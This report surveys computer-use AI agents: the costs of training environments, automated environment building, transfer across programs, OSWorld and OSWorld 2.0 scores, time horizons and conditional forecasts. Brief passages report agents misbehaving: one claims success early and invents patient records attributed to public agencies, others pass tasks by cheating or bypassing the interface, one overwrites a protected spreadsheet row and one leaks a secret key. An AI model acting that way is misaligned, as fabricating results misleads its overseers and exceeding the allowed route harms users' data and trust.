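The largest projects already use a great deal of computing. *Qwen-CUA* had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors for practice on its 40,000 verifiable tasks. EvoCUA's system can keep more than 100,000 simulated computers running and start tens of thousands within a minute, according to Xue and colleagues. EvoCUA's experiments used more than one million accelerator hours, which would cost over $2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour.

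Training agents on real, rented devices is expensive. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use small apps inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. They put the price of a rented cloud phone at $0.17 a minute. An average attempt took nearly 14 minutes and cost about $2.30. One pass through 1,000 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, would cost about $28,000.

Running imitation apps on the researchers' own computers removed the rental fee. Cao and colleagues count these attempts as free, which leaves out the cost of the computers. Each action took 0.42 seconds instead of 4.81, but a whole attempt was only about twice as fast because the model still took time to process each screen.

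Long tasks cost more because the model does more work. On the 200 long tasks in *Gym-Anything*, an attempt cost about $16 with Gemini 3 Flash and $18 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 completed 27.5% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $65. Reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per task, as in Qwen-CUA, would cost nearly $300 for each round of attempts at one such task at GPT-5.4's price. A laboratory running its own model would pay less than these retail prices.

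### What laboratories pay for environments

Many labs buy environments and tasks from outside companies. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, which it can reuse to train later models. At the usual price, these would have cost several million dollars.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
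| Imitation of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with a way of grading it | Usually $200–2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computation to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize's estimate, cited by Barber and Denain |

Exclusive rights multiply the price of an environment or task by four or five. At the prices in the table, 40,000 tasks would cost $8 million to $80 million to buy and about $96 million to train on. Alibaba probably paid much less for its tasks, because it generated many of them automatically.

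Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. By comparison, they put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research and development compute at about $19 billion.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that laboratories should buy fewer, better tasks, and predicts that they soon will. Mechanize sells environments, so it would benefit from this change. But if training on a task costs $2,400, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by buying one that teaches the model little. The people Barber and Denain interviewed also described quality as the main limit on supply. They worried most about tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and one complained that many imitation websites are too buggy to be useful.

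### Building environments automatically

Coding agents can now do much of the work of building environments. Aggarwal and colleagues used them to turn real programs into training environments:

1. One agent installs a program, fills it with realistic data, such as public medical scans for a radiology program, and takes screenshots as evidence that it works.
2. A second agent checks this evidence and sends back a list of faults for the first agent to fix.
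3. An agent writes about five sample tasks for the program and tries them out.
4. A cheaper model uses the samples to write about 75 more tasks.
5. The system starts each new task and discards it if the opening screen doesn't match the instructions.

The separate check is necessary because the first agent often claims success too early. It may leave the program on a set-up screen or use invented data. In one medical laboratory program, the first agent checked its own work and accepted the patient records as realistic. A different model read the script and found that the first agent had invented the records, although comments in the script attributed them to public health agencies.

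Other projects create new software. Cao and colleagues had a model build a small imitation app for each task from screenshots of attempts on the real app. *SoftwareGym* generates whole desktop programs, such as spreadsheet editors and mail programs, and varies their layouts so that an agent can't rely on one design.

| Project | Output | Building cost | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Gym-Anything* | 200 real programs with 12,103 tasks | – | 88.9% of sampled tasks started correctly |
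| *GUI-GENESIS* | 1,118 imitation apps | $302 in total | 82.65% passed their own tests within five tries |
| *SoftwareGym* | 182 new desktop programs | About $71 each | 91.5% of interface tests passed after repairs |

The 182 SoftwareGym programs cost about $13,000 in total, less than the usual price of one commercial imitation website. But the yields in the table probably overstate quality. SoftwareGym used the same tests to guide repairs and to measure the result, and the model that built each GUI-GENESIS app also wrote its test. Cao and colleagues also trained on the apps that failed.

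SoftwareGym's repairs depended on running the programs. In a separate experiment, two rounds of repair guided by mouse-and-keyboard tests raised the pass rate from 50.4% to 83.1%. When the coding agents could read only the source code, the rate instead fell slightly, to 48.8%.

Grading is harder to automate than installation. Aggarwal and colleagues compared three kinds of automatic grader with human judgement on 60 attempts. Programs that a model wrote to check the work agreed with people only 43.3% of the time, often because they could not read the files the agent produced. A vision-language model agreed 81.7% of the time when it gave a single verdict, and 93.3% when it had a checklist and the correct answers. The researchers did not complete every task themselves, so some tasks may be impossible.

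Long tasks are especially hard to build and check. Qwen-CUA divides a long workflow into phases, each with its own check. Once a phase works, it saves the state of the computer and starts the next phase from there. It can then join the phases into one long task without checking the whole task at once.

### Training on one program and testing on another

Cheap environments are most valuable if practice in one program also improves an agent's performance in others. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by training their small model on a quarter of the 200 programs. Its average score rose from 16.7 to 24.2 on those programs, but only from 12.3 to 14.1 on the rest.

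The researchers repeated the experiment with half of the programs and compared both models with one trained on all 200. The two models achieved 65–87% of the full model's gain on programs they had practised with, but only 22–27% on unfamiliar programs. Most of the benefit therefore came from practice with the particular program, although practice with other programs also helped.

*SoftwareGym* found much better transfer. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on its synthetic programs, without any of OSWorld's applications, and compared it with the same model trained on those applications. The table gives pass@3 on 244 OSWorld tasks.

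| Application | Before training | Trained on synthetic programs | Trained on OSWorld's applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 28.3% | 58.7% | 54.4% |
| VS Code (code editor) | 30.4% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| GIMP (image editor) | 53.9% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Thunderbird (e-mail) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| VLC (video player) | 47.1% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| Writer (documents) | 56.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
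| Calc (spreadsheets) | 27.7% | 31.9% | 44.7% |
| Impress (slides) | 48.9% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| All eight | 41.4% | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Overall, training on synthetic programs produced 78% of the gain from training on OSWorld's own applications, but the share varied widely by application. For Chrome, VS Code and GIMP, the synthetic programs were at least as useful as the real ones. For Calc and Impress, they produced only about a quarter of the gain, close to the share that Aggarwal and colleagues found on unfamiliar programs. Each application has at most 47 tasks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

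The two studies' results probably differ because they held out different kinds of programs. SoftwareGym's held-out programs were new to the agent, but they include a browser, a code editor and a spreadsheet program, so the agent had practised the same kinds of work. The programs in *Gym-Anything* range from astronomy to accounting, and an unfamiliar one may require knowledge that the agent wouldn't have learned from practising on the others. The *Gym-Anything* model is also much smaller, and Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at applying what they learn to new programs.

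Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on OSWorld's applications raised the score on SoftwareGym's test by 7.5 points, about half the 14.2-point gain from training on the synthetic programs. CUA-Master's gains also shrank by about half on other operating systems.

A strong general model can perform much better on new programs than a specialist with a similar OSWorld score. EvoCUA-32B outscored the far larger Kimi K2.5 on OSWorld (67.6% to 63.5%) but scored only 35.0% on SoftwareGym's new programs, where Kimi K2.5 scored 62.5%.

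### Is the present approach a dead end?

Developers disagree about whether more environments and larger models will be enough. In CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues treat the range of environments as something to scale up, as well as the number of tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues expect further scaling to produce stronger agents, and Qwen-CUA concludes that its recipe continues to benefit from larger models.

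Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) calls larger models and more tokens "a dead end". The company argues that agents score well by avoiding the interface. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by reading the website's code and sending the reservation directly to its server. Steelman Labs proposes that a larger model plan while a separate, fast model controls the mouse and keyboard. The company is developing such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It offers a demonstration video but no benchmark score.

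Progress on long tasks counts against the "dead end" claim. Qwen-CUA scored much higher than Qwen3.7 on OSWorld 2.0 while using the same cycle of screenshots and actions that Steelman Labs criticises. Navigator n2, which has 27 billion parameters, also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on partial completion. More training can evidently still help, even without a very large model.

Agents don't always bypass the interface. The grader in *Gym-Anything* gives no credit to an agent that bypasses the program or invents results. In about 3,000 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash, the grader flagged about 1.5% of the high-scoring ones. Bypassing may be more common with other models, or on websites that an agent can control through code.

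Steelman Labs has better support for its claim that operating the interface remains a bottleneck. In failed attempts, Gemini 3 Flash spent 78% of its steps repeating actions that had not worked, compared with 39% in successful ones. The company also points to WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions and that people complete over 95% of the time. Because most harnesses are slow to return a screenshot, more training tasks alone won't enable an agent to react in half a second. A fast controller might, but adding one would produce a one-time gain.

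The transfer results partly support each side. If practice in one program gives only a quarter of the possible gain in an unfamiliar one, developers can't rely on a few hundred environments to prepare an agent for all software. But they can train on more programs, so poor transfer makes the present approach expensive rather than impossible.

Aggarwal and colleagues listed about 16,600 programs used at work and found about 3,400 that they could install and run freely. At SoftwareGym's price, building environments for all 3,400 would cost about $240,000. If each program had 60 tasks, the computation for training would cost about $490 million at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, which is less than the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in one year.

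The other four fifths of the programs are harder to cover because many need a paid licence, an organisation's account or special hardware. Developers would have to buy access, work with the companies that make the programs, or train on imitations of them.

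## What can be forecast once the one-time gains are spent?

Training on thousands more programs could keep improving agents, but OSWorld can no longer measure much of the improvement. The best score rose by 74 points in the 28 months to August 2026, or about 2.6 points a month. At that rate, Claude Fable 5's 86.0% would be followed by an impossible score above 100% early in 2027. The rate also combines gains from sources that have ended, such as repairs to the test, with gains from sources that may continue, such as training on new tasks.

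### Why the line bends

The strongest models already have almost the same OSWorld score. In figures collected by R&D World (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are 1.6 points apart. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, they are 10.8 points apart. On OSWorld 2.0, by Anthropic's figures, they are 10.4 points apart in partial completion. Claude Fable 5 is clearly the better agent, but OSWorld has too few unsolved tasks left to show the difference.

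Even without a ceiling, a mixture of one-time and repeatable gains would slow down. Suppose repeatable gains add 4 points every quarter, while one-time gains add 8 points in the first quarter and half as much in each later one. The total gain in quarter n is then:

gain = 4 + 8 × (1/2)^(n − 1)

| Period | Repeatable gain | One-time gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 4 | 8 | 12 |
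| Second quarter | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Third quarter | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth quarter | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second year | 16 | 0.9 | 16.9 |
| Third year | 16 | 0.1 | 16.1 |

The score rises by 31 points in the first year. A forecaster who expects another 31 in the second year will overestimate the gain by 14 points, even though the repeatable part does not slow.

A forecaster can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If every gain were temporary and gains shrank by 25% each quarter, the first four quarters would bring 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 points. Each figure is within one point of the table's, a difference smaller than the variation between identical runs on OSWorld. But the second year would bring only about 10 points and the third about 3. A forecaster can't distinguish these two cases from the scores alone in time to be useful, and so needs separate evidence about the causes.

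Gains also shrink as scores approach 100%. If an agent's odds of success rise by a factor of 1.85 every few months, a score of 50% becomes 65%, then 77%, 86% and 92%. The gain falls from 15 points to 6, even though the odds rise by the same factor each time.

### A harder test

The median workflow in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

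In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It must read a guide to an old reimbursement website, find receipts in an e-mail account, match them to bank charges, and copy employee details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new e-mail arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

The user is a language model that answers questions from a fixed set of facts about the task, and an agent that never asks has to guess. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent asks when it should, and ten change while the agent is working, so asking questions and adapting to changes don't affect the total score much. Far more tasks require the agent to combine several sources (46) or work out information that isn't stated (43).

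Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, which a program checks against the final state of the computer. A language model judges what is hard for a program to check, such as whether an e-mail suits its purpose, and these judgements make up about 12% of the total score. Two people solved each task from start to finish. Several leading agents then attempted it, to expose shortcuts that earned undeserved credit and valid solutions that the checkers rejected.

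A language model also proposed tasks for the test, but it tended to combine unrelated operations and invent unrealistic files. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. If developers have the same difficulty, long training tasks will be harder to generate automatically than short ones.

### How agents fail on long workflows

Agents failed more often because they lost track of a requirement or missed a change than because they couldn't click or write code, which was seldom the problem. In a purchasing task, new chat messages overrode earlier rules while the agent was working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left the existing rows intact but missed one approval.

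Other failures happened because agents didn't ask for missing information or check their work. Some weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa form instead of asking the user for the missing financial documents. In an engineering program, agents read the dimensions from a drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

Agents failed a booking task for a different reason. A pop-up kept moving around the screen, and by the time the agent clicked the close button, it was no longer there. People handle this easily. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents (five models averaged more than 70% partial completion) and 44% were hard (they averaged less than 30%).

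These failures need different fixes. A faster harness might fix the moving pop-up failure once and for all. To keep track of changing instructions over hundreds of actions, agents probably need practice on many long tasks, which are expensive to build and run.

Some agents also made progress in ways a user might not want. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their attempts. One agent accidentally published a secret access key in a code project.

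### Scores since June 2026

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result when the test appeared in June 2026. The table compares it with the main results since then, mostly from Steel.dev. Snorkel AI, which ran two of the tests, helped create OSWorld 2.0. A dash means no binary score is given.

| Agent | Partial | Binary | Tester and conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The test's creators |
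| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, August version |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, August version, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |
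| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | OpenAI, August version, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google, August version, offline tasks only, best of three runs |

Changes to the tasks and grading probably added substantially to the apparent 23-point rise in partial completion between late June and early September. OpenAI points out that Anthropic made these changes for Claude Fable 5.1. Tabbit reproduces a table from the release of Fable 5.1 in which Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% and Claude Fable 5 scores 72.9%, which are 4.8 and 6.8 points higher than Anthropic had reported before. If the changes raised Fable 5.1's score by a similar amount, it would have scored about 71% to 73% under the old conditions, roughly level with GPT-6 Astra.

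Most of the comparable rise therefore came early. Partial completion reached 70.6% with Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 24 July, and rose only about two more percentage points by early September.

Binary completion has more room for improvement. It rose from 20.6% to 31.4% with Opus 5, a gain of about 12 tasks. Fable 5.1's 41.7% would be another large gain, but the published figures don't show how much of that gain came from the modified conditions.

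A higher partial completion score also does not guarantee a higher binary one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at maximum effort instead of medium, its partial completion rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its binary completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a loss of one task. Simular's agent Sai scores 73.0% on partial completion, above Claude Opus 5, but completes only 28.3% of tasks in full.

By late November, Steel.dev's list had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model except Argon, so the lack of a new record since September is weak evidence of a plateau. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of long professional tasks. But graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, so these scores are a poor measure of how well the models operate a screen.

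The gains of summer 2026 came after most of the one-time gains on the original test had been made. Repairs to OSWorld's checkers and familiarity with its tasks can't explain progress on new workflows. However, a new test also offers new one-time gains. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 issue several actions per turn raised its partial completion from 49.3% to 54.8%, and the new test's August version changed some tasks and grading. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is probably too large for these changes to explain fully, so developers probably still had other ways to improve their agents in July.

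### Time horizons

Comparing progress on two tests requires a scale that doesn't end at 100%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent would complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for several kinds of work with a logistic curve, which can be written as:

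success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the agent's horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the success rate is 50%. METR's average value of β on software tasks is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it couldn't estimate β and assumed a value of 0.6. It then searched for the horizon that would produce each agent's score. It also lengthened the human times to allow for the 28% of attempts in which people failed.

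In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. METR considers the OSWorld estimate very uncertain because METR had no other test of operating a computer from images of the screen, and because the method can be badly wrong when a horizon is far from the typical length of a test's tasks.

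METR has not repeated the comparison with newer agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, covers only software tasks and still refers readers to the 2025 study for other kinds of work. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the earlier measurements, which included only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay in 2025.

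METR's formula gives a rough update for computer use if we treat every task in a test as having the median length.

| Agent | Test | Score | Implied horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer-Using Agent, January 2025 | OSWorld | 38.1% | 1.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.4% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, binary | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
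| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, binary | 31.4% | 39 minutes |

The two estimates for Claude Opus 4.8 are surprisingly close, given that one test's tasks take about two minutes and the other's about an hour and a half. The agreement is partly luck, because faulty tasks lower the first estimate and the two tests measured people with different levels of skill. Still, both estimates imply that the horizon doubled about every four and a half to five months from January 2025, close to the rate in METR's study.

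The increase from 20 to 39 minutes would be a doubling in a month or two, but it depends on 12 tasks and two different testers. A single score near 31% on 108 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points.

OSWorld 2.0 questions whether trends from software tasks fully apply to computer use. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but they also failed many short tasks that required good timing or visual checks. If such tasks remain hard, binary completion could stop rising well below 100% even as agents get better at long workflows.

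### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have so far predicted OSWorld scores fairly well over periods of less than a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most recruited through a newsletter and social media. When they made their forecasts, the best score was 24.5%, and their median prediction for the end of 2025 was 60%. By then, the best single model had reached 66.3%, and Agent S3 had reached 72.6% with ten attempts per task. The median was too low by 6 or 13 points, depending on whether repeated attempts count.

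Some of the survey's more optimistic forecasters expected engineers to remove the remaining obstacles one by one. More cautious ones thought OSWorld required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers this argument overstated, since agents can do much of the test without using the graphical interface.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, was too optimistic about timing. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending straight-line trends, including trends in benchmark scores. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), the scenario predicted that the OSWorld score would rise from 38% to 65% by mid-2025.

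CoAct-1 had reached 60.8% by early August. Agent S3 passed 65% on 3 October with ten attempts per task, and in November Claude Opus 4.5 became the first single model to do so. If the forecast's deadline was the end of August, progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace with repeated attempts and about two thirds without them.

Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* objected that the prediction was for the original test, while the later scores came from the repaired one. One concluded that progress had been much slower than predicted, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on the repaired test than on the original. But most agents gained much less from the repairs than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

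*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress of all kinds ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, or about 75% if every prediction counts equally. OSWorld's progress relative to its forecast was therefore fairly typical.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of software time horizons already looked too low by early March.

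These forecasts covered a period when OSWorld scores were in the middle of the scale and several causes were raising them at once. Their accuracy is no evidence that the same method works near a ceiling. OSWorld 2.0's binary scores are now about where OSWorld's were in early 2025, so they are a better subject for the next forecast.

### Conditional forecasts

If the horizon keeps doubling every four to five months, the best binary score on OSWorld 2.0 would rise from Claude Opus 5's 31.4% to about 65% to 75% by July 2027. The margin of error in the starting score alone could move this forecast by around nine points in either direction, and faulty tasks could lower it. The forecast assumes that the sources of progress stay about the same. The figures below are rough judgements of what would happen if they changed.

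| Condition | Best binary score by July 2027 | What else to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments keep multiplying and general models keep improving | 65–75% | Fastest gains in the kinds of software that developers can imitate |
| The same, but harness gains end | 60–70% | Special harnesses add almost nothing to new models |
| General models stall, but training for computer use continues | About 50% | Specialised agents improve while general test scores stay flat |

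Progress will probably slow only a little once harnesses stop improving. The largest measured harness gain on OSWorld 2.0 is StateAct's 6.3 points, and on the original OSWorld, new models have usually caught up with special harnesses within weeks. To measure how much harnesses still contribute, a tester could run an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness. If the new model keeps nearly all of its lead in the old harness, the end of harness gains would have little effect.

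If training environments are the main cause of the gains, agents should improve most on web forms, office programs and other software that developers can copy cheaply, and much less on unfamiliar specialist programs. Equal improvement on programs that no developer had used for training would instead suggest that general ability was responsible. A long plateau on unfamiliar programs, despite a growing supply of environments, would suggest that practice was no longer carrying over to them.

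The third forecast assumes that the horizon would double about every nine months, half as fast as before. Qwen-CUA's lead over Qwen3.7 suggests that training for computer use can raise scores without a better general model. But that training brought Qwen-CUA only to about the level of the best general models of June 2026, so its lead is weaker evidence that such training could push the record far beyond them. To check this, developers could keep one base model fixed and publish its OSWorld 2.0 score after each new round of computer-use training. If those scores kept rising while the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed flat for the best general models, gains in computer use would no longer depend on general progress.

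All these comparisons require the same test version, the same grader, and both binary and partial scores. Results since June 2026 rarely meet those conditions.
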